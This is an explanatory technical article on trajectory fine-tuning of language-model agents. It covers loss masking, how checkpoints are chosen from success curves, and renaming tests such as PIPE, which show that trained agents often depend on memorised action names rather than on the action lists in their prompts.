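# Trajectory fine-tuning of language-model agents: how success curves can mislead the choice of checkpoint

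## Training agents on recorded trajectories and picking a checkpoint

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model writes. The model receives a task and a list of available actions, writes one action as text, and gets back an observation, such as a web page, a database result or an error message. It then writes another action, and so on until the task ends or the run reaches a step limit. A trajectory is the record of one run, containing the task and every action and observation in order.

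Developers often improve a weaker model through trajectory fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the actions in trajectories that a stronger model produced. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as a standard component of agent training and calls it trajectory-SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt and the tools, turns the model's text into commands, and controls how much of the history the model sees. For example, *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) uses BrowserGym to drive the browser and structure the set of actions, and AgentLab to handle the design of the agent. The interface consists of the action names, their descriptions and the format in which the agent must call them. An action's effect is separate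 from the interface, so a command that presses a button does the same thing to the page whether it is named "click" or "press".

### One shopping task, from teacher to student

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store built from 1.18 million Amazon products and 12,087 shopping requests written by crowd workers. The agent moves between a search page, results pages, product pages and pages of further product detail, either by searching for text or by choosing a button on the page. The original paper mostly writes the button action as `choose[...]`. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which adapted the store to test general language models, writes it as `click[...]`, and most later work does the same.

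Liu and colleagues print one complete run, which they show to each model as a demonstration. The request is for a long-lasting 6.76-ounce bottle of the perfume L'Eau d'Issey for under $100. The agent writes `search[l'eau d'issey 6.76 fl oz bottle price < 100.00]` and gets a page of results. It then writes `click[B000VOHH8I]`, the code of a bottle that costs $64.98, `click[6.76 fl oz (pack of 1)]` to pick the size, and `click[Buy Now]`, which ends the run. Before each action it writes a "thought", a sentence or so of reasoning.

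Suppose that a teacher model produced this run. The store scores the purchase automatically:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is low when the agent buys the wrong kind of product, and the price term is either 1 or 0. If the request specifies one attribute (long lasting), one option (the size) and a price limit, buying the right bottle earns 3/3 = 1, and buying it without clicking the size earns 2/3.

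Yao and colleagues report two figures based on this reward. The task score is the average reward times 100, and the success rate is the share of requests with a reward of exactly 1. The two can differ widely. Their best agent had a task score of 62.4 but a success rate of 28.7 per cent. AgentBench uses the average reward for WebShop, so a figure labelled "success" for this environment is often an average reward.

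The next step is to discard most of the runs. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher on 1,485 requests from WebShop's training split and kept only the runs with a reward of 1. That left 351 runs, or 23.6 per cent, with an average of 3.68 turns each. This filter would keep the perfume run but remove the version without the size click. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered runs had a combined score of 1.96 on the kinds of task in the training set, compared with 1.34 for one trained on unfiltered runs (the scale sets the average of the compared models at 1).

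The procedure has hardly changed since 2023, although the teacher models have. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out statistical tests, starts with 4,611 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and keeps the 3,851 that pass its checks, including a check that the conclusion matches the known answer.

### What the training loss scores

Training software now lays each surviving run out as one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words): the prompt with its list of actions, the request, the first page, the teacher's thought and action, the next page, and so on. The student model reads this sequence and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

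$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i} m_i \,\log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

averaged over the trajectories. Here $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, $z_{<i}$ is everything before it, and the mask $m_i$ is 1 if the teacher wrote the token and 0 otherwise. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains an agent on physics problems, gives the loss in this form. In the perfume run the mask is 1 on the thoughts, on the words "search" and "click", on the brackets and on what stands inside them. It is 0 on the prompt, the request and every page that the store returned.

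The list of actions and the web pages have a mask of 0, so predicting them does not count toward the loss, but the student still receives them as context. *TriPhysBench* distinguishes the loss mask, which selects the tokens that count toward the loss, from the attention mask, which determines the tokens the model can attend to. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a project on training data for tool use, likewise includes the full tool descriptions in every training example and computes the loss only on the assistant's own tokens. The student can therefore use the description of "click", but the loss does not measure whether it does.

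If the teacher wrote "click" and the student gives that token a probability of 0.5, the token adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the sum; at 0.99 it adds about 0.01. Any probability the student places on "press" does not reduce the loss, even though a reader would call the two words equivalent, because the loss only counts the probability of the exact token the teacher wrote.

Papers differ in how much weight they give each part of a trajectory during training. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds up the log-probabilities of thoughts and actions with equal weight. *EviScene* (2026), on agents that check the factual accuracy of images, gives tool calls and the final report a weight of 2 and reasoning a weight of 1.

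During this training the student never acts. Every prediction follows the teacher's earlier actions from a successful run, so the student does not face the consequences of its own mistakes until it acts in the store itself.

### The benchmarks and the training sets drawn from them

AgentBench combines WebShop with seven other environments: a Linux terminal, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, the text-based household game ALFWorld, and Mind2Web, which consists of tasks on real websites. Liu and colleagues built it to compare 27 existing models on 1,091 test tasks, and found that open models performed far worse than commercial ones. To close that gap, Zeng and colleagues ran their teacher on six of the eight environments, starting from 35,341 instructions, and ended with a training set of 1,866 trajectories called AgentInstruct. They trained versions of Meta's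 Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on it, and called the resulting models AgentLM.

The gains on familiar tasks were large. On WebShop, the 7-billion-parameter model's reward rose from 4.4 to 63.6 and the 70-billion model's from 1.5 to 64.9, while GPT-4, the teacher, scored 58.6. The students plausibly overtook their teacher because they imitated only its successes. Zeng and colleagues trained on a mix of 20 per cent trajectories and 80 per cent ordinary chat data. When they left out the chat data, the 7-billion model's combined score on unfamiliar agent tasks fell from 0.67 to 0.09.

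In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined AgentInstruct with a much larger set of tool-use examples from ToolBench. They argued that the trajectories used in earlier work mix reasoning with a rigid output format. The student learns the format quickly, and its loss on the format becomes low while its loss on the content is still high. They therefore rewrote about 90 per cent of the data as natural conversation, left 10 per cent in the old format, and trained Llama 2 models, also called Agent-FLAN, on the result.

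Xi and colleagues' AgentGym covers 14 environments, some of which also appear in AgentBench. Its trajectories come from human annotators and strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and are again filtered for correctness. There are two sets of trajectories, AgentTraj and the larger AgentTraj-L. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.5 on WebShop before training, 66.5 after training on AgentTraj and 73.5 after training on AgentTraj-L. Gu and colleagues later trained newer models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on AgentGym's trajectories.

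| Training set | Source of the runs | Examples | From WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentInstruct | Six AgentBench environments | 1,866 | 351 |
| Agent-FLAN data, before rewriting | AgentInstruct and ToolBench | 24,703 | 351 |
| AgentTraj | AgentGym | 6,130 | 1,000 |
| AgentTraj-L | AgentGym | 14,485 | 3,930 |

### Checkpoints and success curves

At each training step, the software computes the loss on a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly. An epoch is one pass through the training set; with 1,866 trajectories in batches of 64, it would take about 30 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Vattikonda and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the successful runs of a 70-billion-parameter one. They saved checkpoints at regular intervals and used several as starting points for further training by trial and error.

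Developers commonly measure a checkpoint by its validation loss or its success rate. Validation loss is the training loss computed on trajectories held out of training. It takes little compute, since the model only has to process finished runs, but it measures token-by-token agreement with the teacher. The success rate is the share of test tasks that the agent completes when it acts on its own. To draw a success curve, a developer runs each checkpoint on the same test tasks and plots the success rate against the number of training steps or epochs.

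Measuring success takes much more compute. AgentBench's 200 WebShop test tasks take about five turns each, so one point on the success curve requires around 1,000 model calls. The full benchmark requires about 13,000 calls per point, so a curve with eight points requires over 100,000.

The points on the curve are also noisy, so a small rise or fall may be due to chance. If an agent's true success rate is 65 per cent, a test on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. On 20 tasks, which is all that AgentGym provides for some of its tool-use environments, the standard error is nearly 11 points.

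### Which copy to keep

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint. In their main training runs, Gu and colleagues trained for one epoch without validation data and saved only the final checkpoint. This is reasonable when the run is short and the developer knows from experience how long it should be.

Another common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), in which a team of agents supplies its own training data, uses this rule. It saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and measures validation loss every 150 steps and at the end, using the same mask as in training. It does not use separate judgments of the quality of the agents' work to choose the checkpoint.

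Developers who care more about finished tasks than about agreement with the teacher pick the checkpoint at the highest point on the success curve. Because the curve is noisy, Vattikonda and colleagues average each point with its neighbours, in a window of three, and select the checkpoint with the best smoothed score. They report that checkpoint's unsmoothed score. A later section reviews experiments on how well these rules pick good agents.

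Checkpoint selection means choosing among saved copies of a model. People often confuse it with early stopping, in which a developer watches a score during training and ends the run once the score has failed to improve for a set number of measurements. Suppose the success rates after eight successive epochs would be 40, 52, 58, 57, 56, 61, 63 and 62 per cent. A rule that stops after two measurements without a new best would end the run at epoch 5 and leave epoch 3, at 58 per cent, as the best copy. A developer who let the run finish would keep epoch 7, at 63 per cent. Early stopping saves computation but misses any later improvement. Selection can recover any saved copy, but it requires training to the end and testing more copies. Both methods depend entirely on the score that the developer watches.

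The score used to pick a checkpoint nearly always comes from the interface that the teacher used. In *EviScene*, for example, the teacher works through "the same agent interface used at inference", that is, when the trained agent is in use. Sharing an interface is practical because the recorded actions run without translation and the student's results can be compared directly with the teacher's and with published ones. Developers do vary the tasks: Vattikonda and colleagues test their agents on new instances of the training tasks and on entirely new tasks, but the commands for clicking and typing stay the same. Gu and colleagues point out that when recording and evaluation share an interface, the student has already seen the exact action names and formats it will need in the test. An agent that read the list of actions and one that wrote "click" out of habit could both buy the perfume, so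 a rising success curve alone does not show which kind of agent training is producing.

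## Why success on the training interface cannot show what the agent learned

In the perfume example, an agent that reads its list of actions sends the store the same text, `click[Buy Now]`, as an agent that would write it whatever the list contained. The store's software receives only that text, so it completes the same purchase and awards the same reward in both cases.

Let $\pi(h, I)$ be the action an agent writes, where $h$ is the task and everything that has happened so far, and $I$ is the interface the agent is shown. Let $I_0$ be the teacher's interface.

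1. A test on the original interface keeps $I$ fixed at $I_0$, so it only reveals the values of $\pi(h, I_0)$.
2. Two agents can agree on $\pi(h, I_0)$ for every $h$ and still disagree once the interface changes. An agent that reads the list and an agent that recalls trained strings are such a pair.
3. The environment responds only to the text of an action, so two agents that agree on every $\pi(h, I_0)$ complete the same tasks and earn the same score.

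The score therefore cannot distinguish the two agents. Adding test tasks does not help, even if they were absent from training, because they vary $h$ but keep $I$ fixed. Gu and colleagues apply this to trained agents, arguing that a higher benchmark score after trajectory fine-tuning could come from a better understanding of what the actions do, from memorised names and formats, or from both.

The score is still useful because it measures how often the agent completes tasks under the familiar names, and a low score is a bad sign for either kind of agent. Real agents also make mistakes that this idealised pair does not, so the scores of a reader and a reciter might differ by a point or two, but we could not tell from the scores what caused the difference.

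### Why training need not favour reading

So far the argument shows only that both kinds of agent are possible. What lowers the loss determines which kind training tends to produce. Within one environment, every training run typically opens with the same list of actions, so the list cannot help the agent predict anything that varies.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $A$ be the next action, $D$ the description of the actions, and $X$ the rest of the context. The information that $D$ adds about $A$ is

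$$I(A; D \mid X) = H(D \mid X) - H(D \mid A, X) \le H(D \mid X)$$

where $H(D \mid X)$, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain the description remains to someone who has seen everything else. If the rest of the context gives away the environment, and each environment has a single description, that uncertainty is zero. The lowest attainable loss is then the same with the description or without it. This holds even for a training set that spans many environments, since a request for perfume is hard to mistake for a Linux terminal.

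Robotics researchers derived the same bound for robots that follow written instructions. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators usually record one task over and over in one scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) notes that a recording contains many video frames but only one instruction. *APT* (2026) restates the bound in terms of the loss. If the scene leaves at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best policy that uses it.

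Lian and colleagues then trained a robot policy without any instructions and compared it with the ordinary version on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

| LIBERO test set | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene has one task, and the experiment shows that a policy can do without the instruction. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer serve several tasks, and the policy without instructions fails. An agent environment with one fixed list of actions resembles the sets with one task per scene. However, the experiment does not show that a policy given the instruction ignores it.

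The bound therefore favours neither reading nor reciting, so something else must determine which one the agent learns. *APT* argues that training from a randomly initialised action module leans towards the policy that uses fewer inputs, because that policy is simpler. A language model starts out differently, because it can already copy a name from a prompt.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this directly on language models. They trained two models, a Qwen and a Llama, on 3,981 pairs of a position and the correct move in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. At test time they changed the names in the prompt, for instance to the numbers 1 to 4. The trained Qwen model solved 98 per cent of puzzles under the original names and none under any of three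 new sets.

They also built a "fake" environment, in which the prompt specifies the new names but the game accepts only the old ones, so an agent that follows its prompt must fail. Qwen solved 93 per cent of the puzzles and Llama 90 per cent. Both models could still play Sokoban, but they were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

Each of these training examples was a single move with no reasoning, which is much simpler than an agent trajectory. When Lin and colleagues trained on answers that included reasoning, still with the fixed prompt, Qwen solved 73, 80 and 22 per cent of puzzles under the three new sets of names, and Llama solved 32, 43 and 21 per cent. Agent trajectories usually include reasoning, so these milder results are probably more relevant to them.

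### What pulls the other way

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already follows instructions. Early in training, Lin and colleagues' models mostly used the new names when the prompt asked for them, but the share of such answers then fell rapidly. A developer who stops early or trains gently may keep more of the model's initial ability to read the names from the prompt.

An agent can also retain an ability that it does not use. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined five robot models that take instructions. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the models' internal activations with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet the prompt affected behaviour mainly where the scene left the goal unclear. One exception, SmolVLA, failed all 500 LIBERO episodes when given a null prompt, so models do not always learn to ignore an instruction that their training data make redundant.

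Training on many environments also helps, although a model could in principle memorise one list of actions for each. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied whether small models memorise answers or read them from the input. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. In the basic setup, each class of image kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label or copy it from the eight examples if the class appeared there. Copying became stronger as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and stronger again when each class had several possible labels. By analogy, more environments and more varied names should make an agent rely more on its prompt, and experiments that deliberately vary the names support this.

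Repetition in training favours memorising over reading from context. According to the theory in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the excess error of a memorised prediction shrinks roughly as $\log N / N$, where $N$ is the number of times the same input has appeared. The error of a prediction read from context cannot fall below a minimum set by the irrelevant material there. The model therefore comes to rely on memory for inputs that recur often enough. The word "click" is plausibly one of these, since it occurs thousands of times in AgentTraj-L's 3,930 WebShop runs and always means the same thing. The same researchers found that fine-tuning Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data reduced its ability to learn from context.

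Longer training can shift the balance even without such a floor. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), small models first learned to copy labels from the context and later stopped, even though copying was enough to solve every training example. The loss kept falling the whole time. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced the change and found a long period in which both strategies were present. These models learned from scratch on artificial data, so the results suggest which way language-model agents might shift but are weak evidence of when.

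Further training may not move performance outside the training domain in the same direction in every setting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, this performance first dipped and then recovered, and that stronger base models learned procedures that transferred. A failure at an early checkpoint might therefore disappear later.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions do when there are few actions and many runs, and rely on the actions' names when there are many actions. SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory in AgentGym, fits this account, with 26 actions in 2,120 runs. AgentBench fits it poorly, because renaming the actions hurt performance far more in WebShop, which has two actions and 351 runs, than in the knowledge graph task, which has seven actions and 324 runs.

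### A toy model with two numbers

Let $c$ be an agent's task skill, the chance that it completes a task on the original interface. Let $d$ be the chance that it follows the renamed interface on a task it has the skill to complete. Its success rate on the renamed interface is then $c \times d$. The following figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | $c$ | $d$ | Original success | Renamed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
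| Earlier | 0.40 | 0.95 | 40% | 38% |
| Later | 0.55 | 0.50 | 55% | 27.5% |

A developer who watches only the original interface sees a gain of 15 points and keeps the later checkpoint. On the renamed interface, that checkpoint is 10.5 points worse than the earlier one. If $d$ had stayed at 0.95, success on the renamed interface would have risen to about 52 per cent, and the success curve on the original interface would have been the same.

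Measuring the renaming gap, $c(1-d)$, partly fixes this, but the gap grows with skill. If $d$ stays at 0.8 while skill rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the gap widens from 8 to 12 points, although the agent is no more dependent on the old names than before. The ratio of renamed to original success equals $d$, so it stays at 0.8. Developers therefore need the ratio as well as the gap. However, the ratio is unreliable at low scores. If an agent completes one task out of 20 on the original interface, a single lucky or unlucky run on the renamed one can change the ratio greatly.

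The number of actions in a task also affects $d$. Suppose the agent uses the new name with probability $q$ at each action, and a single wrong name makes the run fail. Then $d = q^n$ for a task with $n$ actions. With $q = 0.9$, five actions give $d = 0.59$ and twenty give $d = 0.12$. Training runs in AgentGym average about five rounds in WebShop and twenty in SciWorld, so the same $q$ could give a much lower $d$ in SciWorld. Many environments return an error message for a wrong name and let the agent try again, which makes the real loss smaller than this formula implies.

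### Earlier forms of the argument

Researchers found a related problem in imitation learning before anyone trained language-model agents this way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's actions very well but fails on the road. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

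De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving study. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out expert driving better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989; lower is better), but it had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

In the driving case, a live test exposes the error because the brake light now depends on the network's own braking. But nothing an agent does in WebShop changes the names of the actions, so if it has memorised them, its live runs on the original interface go as well as its predictions did. Measuring success instead of validation loss therefore does not reveal the memorisation.

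Researchers still disagree about causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) isolated a common form in which the policy repeats its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work denies that causal confusion occurs and attributes the failures to covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations the expert never met. It adds that, under either explanation, each instance has needed its own fix unless the developer can keep consulting the expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

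Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make a broader version of this argument in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes, so no test drawn from the same images can show which one the network uses. When they moved the shapes, a simple network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position. They also observe that the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor that works.

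*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. For instance, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, but the first pair leads to a peak with about 30 per cent of people infected at once and the second to a peak of about 5 per cent. Similarly, original success does not determine $d$.

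In a real case from the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, all with similar accuracy on British patients. The models' accuracy on the British test set was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on other patients (rank correlation 0.135).

They distinguish this from failures where the shortcut predicts better than the intended rule. For instance, a skin-cancer classifier gains accuracy by using the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, so removing that cue lowers its accuracy on the training distribution. Memorised action names look more like underspecification, because an agent that reads its prompt can in principle score just as well on the original interface.

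### If the interface never changes

An agent that will only work in one store, under one set of names, loses nothing by memorising those names. De Haan and colleagues concede that misleading cues do no harm when the conditions of training and use are identical, because the cues still hold. For such an agent, original success is the right score and $d$ is irrelevant.

The objection still partly holds when the names sometimes change. If a share $p$ of the agent's tasks will use a renamed interface, its overall success in the toy model is $c(1 - p + pd)$. The earlier checkpoint in the table has higher overall success than the later one only when $p$ exceeds about 0.59, so the later checkpoint, though more brittle, is the better choice for a developer who expects few changes.

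How safe that expectation is depends on who controls the software. If an outside company runs the store and renames an action, the agent's developer can put a translation layer between the agent and the environment. Gu and colleagues' test software is such a layer. It shows the agent new names and converts them back before they reach the environment. Reversing the translation would let an old agent keep using its old names. A translation layer doesn't help with a new tool that has no counterpart in training.

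The objection also does not weaken the identification argument. High success on the original interface supports a prediction about further tasks on that interface. But people who quote benchmark scores usually want to make a broader claim, that the agent can use tools or shop online, and the value of $d$ matters for that claim even if the agent is never used on another interface.

### Whether meaning and interface come apart

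Renaming an action may also change the task, because the name helps explain what the action does. Gu and colleagues had several reviewers check that each synonym kept the original meaning, but some are loose, such as "unseal" for "open" and "rinse" for "flush". In TextCraft, a crafting game, replacing "inventory" with "bag" throughout the prompt produced the instruction to "look-up the game bag by bag". An agent may fail on that instruction even if it reads the prompt carefully.

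New names can evidently make a task harder or easier for reasons unrelated to memorised trajectories, since they also changed the scores of models without trajectory fine-tuning on these environments. On AgentBench's WebShop, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 with the original names to 34.2 with synonyms and 1.25 with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5's score rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols, which would require a $d$ above 1 in the toy model.

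Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations. One fairly clear expectation is that an agent should use the action names its prompt lists. A fair test compares the trained agent with its base model on the same renamed interface. If success collapses for both, the new wording is probably at fault, and if it collapses only for the trained agent, the training is the likelier cause.

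Passing the test would not show that an agent fully understands what an action means. The agent can copy an unfamiliar name from a line whose description it recognises and still be unable to use the action in any way that its training runs did not demonstrate.

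## Tests that rename the actions

Gu and colleagues built a test that changes the interface and leaves the environment as it was. They call it PIPE, short for Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. Its main part is the translation layer mentioned earlier, a wrapper that edits the text passing in each direction. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, a run under synonym renaming goes like this:

1. The wrapper replaces the old action names in the prompt, so the agent reads that it may use `find[keywords]` and `press[value]` rather than `search` and `click`.
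2. The agent writes `press[Buy Now]`.
3. The wrapper translates this back to `click[Buy Now]` and sends it to the store, which completes the purchase as usual.
4. When the store returns a page, the wrapper replaces any old names in it before the agent reads it.
5. If the agent writes `click[Buy Now]`, the wrapper does not send it on. It returns an error instead: "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead."

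The wrapper has to reject the old names in the last step, because otherwise an agent that had memorised "click" could score as well as before. The tasks, the scoring and the effects of the actions stay the same, so apart from chance, a lower score must come from the new wording or from how the agent handles it.

Gu and colleagues tested each agent with the original action names, with synonyms and with symbols. The symbols are meaningless tokens, usually numbered in a fixed order.

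| Environment | Original | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (AgentGym) | go to | navigate to | z1 |
| SciWorld | pour | decant | z19 |
| WebShop (AgentGym) | click | press | z2 |
| WebShop (AgentBench) | click | select | z2 |
| Weather | get_historical_rain | fetch_past_rainfall | z4 |
| Mind2Web | CLICK | PRESS | ZAP |

Tests that replace action names with symbols rely on the descriptions of the actions to convey their meaning, but some prompts described an action with little more than its name. The symbol version of TextCraft reads "You can z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment", and the agent has to work out that z2 is an inventory. Most models without trajectory fine-tuning managed this. On 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate went from 95 to 94 per cent when symbols replaced the names, and that of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba,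 went from 75 to 81 per cent. The rate for Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 42 to 24 per cent.

Gu and colleagues define the gap between the original and renamed scores in two ways, with opposite signs. When they present the method, they subtract the renamed score from the original, so a loss is positive. In their results tables, they subtract the original score from the average of the two renamed scores, so a loss is negative and one number covers both kinds of renaming. If the renaming gap is defined as the original score minus the renamed score, an agent that falls from 50 to 40 per cent has a gap of +10 points, and each kind of renaming has its own gap.

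### Scores at the end of training

On AgentGym's version of ALFWorld, trajectory fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success on the original interface from 46 to 51 per cent. The same training lowered its success from 47 to 36.5 per cent when the actions were renamed with synonyms, and from 52 to 37.5 per cent when they were renamed with symbols. Before training, the model did slightly better with the new names than with the original ones. Afterwards it did 14.5 points worse with synonyms and 13.5 points worse with symbols. A developer who watched only the original interface would have seen a small improvement.

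With 200 test tasks, the difference between two scores near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points if the runs are independent. The gain on the original interface could therefore be due to chance, but the losses of 10.5 and 14.5 points are about two and three standard errors. The other models that Gu and colleagues trained on AgentGym's trajectories also developed large gaps.

| ALFWorld, 200 tasks | Original | Synonym | Symbol |
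|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 50.5 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 55 | 44 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 4B, before | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, before | 22.5 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B, after | 46 | 31.5 | 13 |

After training, Gemma 3 12B's success doubled on the original interface, rose slightly when the actions were renamed with synonyms, and halved when they were renamed with symbols. The improvement with synonyms means that training taught it something about the game that did not depend on the exact names.

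The AgentLM models' scores fell much further. On AgentBench's WebShop, which has 200 tasks and reports the average reward, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM (labelled 14b in Gu and colleagues' table) scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The 7-billion version fell from 55.2 to 1.3 with synonyms and 2.4 with symbols, and the 70-billion version fell from 50.2 to 2.3 and 0. With the new names, the 7-billion and 70-billion models scored about as low as they had before training, so replacing two words removed nearly all the gain from training.

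Gu and colleagues found that renaming the actions often lowered the scores of Agent-FLAN, whose developers had rewritten most of its training data as conversation, less than those of AgentLM. In several environments, however, Agent-FLAN's original score was too low to fall far, including 0 in ALFWorld and 6.3 per cent in the Linux terminal. In WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols.

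An earlier experiment also casts doubt on Agent-FLAN's robustness. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the AgentGym and Agent-FLAN data, then changed the wording of ALFWorld's commands one piece at a time. The comparison model was Llama 3 Instruct, which is the same size but did not have this training.

| Change to ALFWorld's commands | AgentGym data | Agent-FLAN data | Llama 3 Instruct |
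|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 67.2% | 22.4% |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 49.2% | 51.4% | 24.6% |
| "with" becomes "using" in three commands | 29.1% | 21.6% | 23.1% |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 32.8% | 27.6% | 17.9% |

Swapping a preposition in the commands for cleaning, heating and cooling lowered the two trained models' scores by 33 and 46 points but did not lower Llama 3 Instruct's. The trained models had therefore memorised whole phrases as well as names. *AgentRM* (2025) used the same changes and revised the examples in the prompt to match, which gives an agent a second place to copy the new wording from.

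In other environments, training still helped after the actions were renamed, most clearly in SciWorld and AgentGym's WebShop (200 tasks each). Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Environment and model | Original | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
| SciWorld, Gemma 3 12B | 38.7 → 84.7 | 35.8 → 57.1 | 29.7 → 50.6 |
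| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |
| WebShop, Gemma 3 4B | 28.3 → 85.8 | 11.6 → 50.6 | 16.1 → 75.0 |

SciWorld uses a graded reward. Gu and colleagues list WebShop's figures as success rates, but figures such as 86.41 are probably average rewards, because a success rate on 200 tasks would be a multiple of 0.5%.

In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B gained 26 points on the original interface, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. Across the four models, between a sixth and a little over half of the original gain carried over to the new names. Gu and colleagues interpret this partial transfer to mean that training both improves the agent's understanding of what the actions do and makes it depend on their names. In WebShop, about nine-tenths of Qwen3-8B's gain carried over.

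That last result is surprising next to AgentLM's collapse, because both experiments use the same store with the same two actions. But Qwen3-8B is a much newer model than Llama 2, it was trained on about eleven times as many WebShop runs as AgentLM, and its test renamed the actions to "find" and "press" instead of "query" and "select". Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and no experiment has separated them. The Qwen3-8B result does show that an agent can learn to shop from recorded runs without collapsing when "click" is renamed.

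### Old names that survive an error message

What agents do after an error message is a more direct check of whether they fall back on old names. In one WebShop run, a trained agent wrote `click[delft]` to pick a colour. The wrapper returned an error message with the instruction to use "press", and the agent's next action was `click[xx-large]`. In an ALFWorld run, an agent wrote "go to desk 1", received the instruction to use "navigate to", and then wrote "go to drawer 1".

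Gu and colleagues counted calls to the old action names across AgentGym. The table shows the trained agents' average number of these calls per task, first when synonyms replaced the names and then when symbols did.

| Trained agent | ALFWorld | SciWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 / 0.39 | 3.69 / 6.70 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 / 0.28 | 3.90 / 5.31 | 0.39 / 0.01 |
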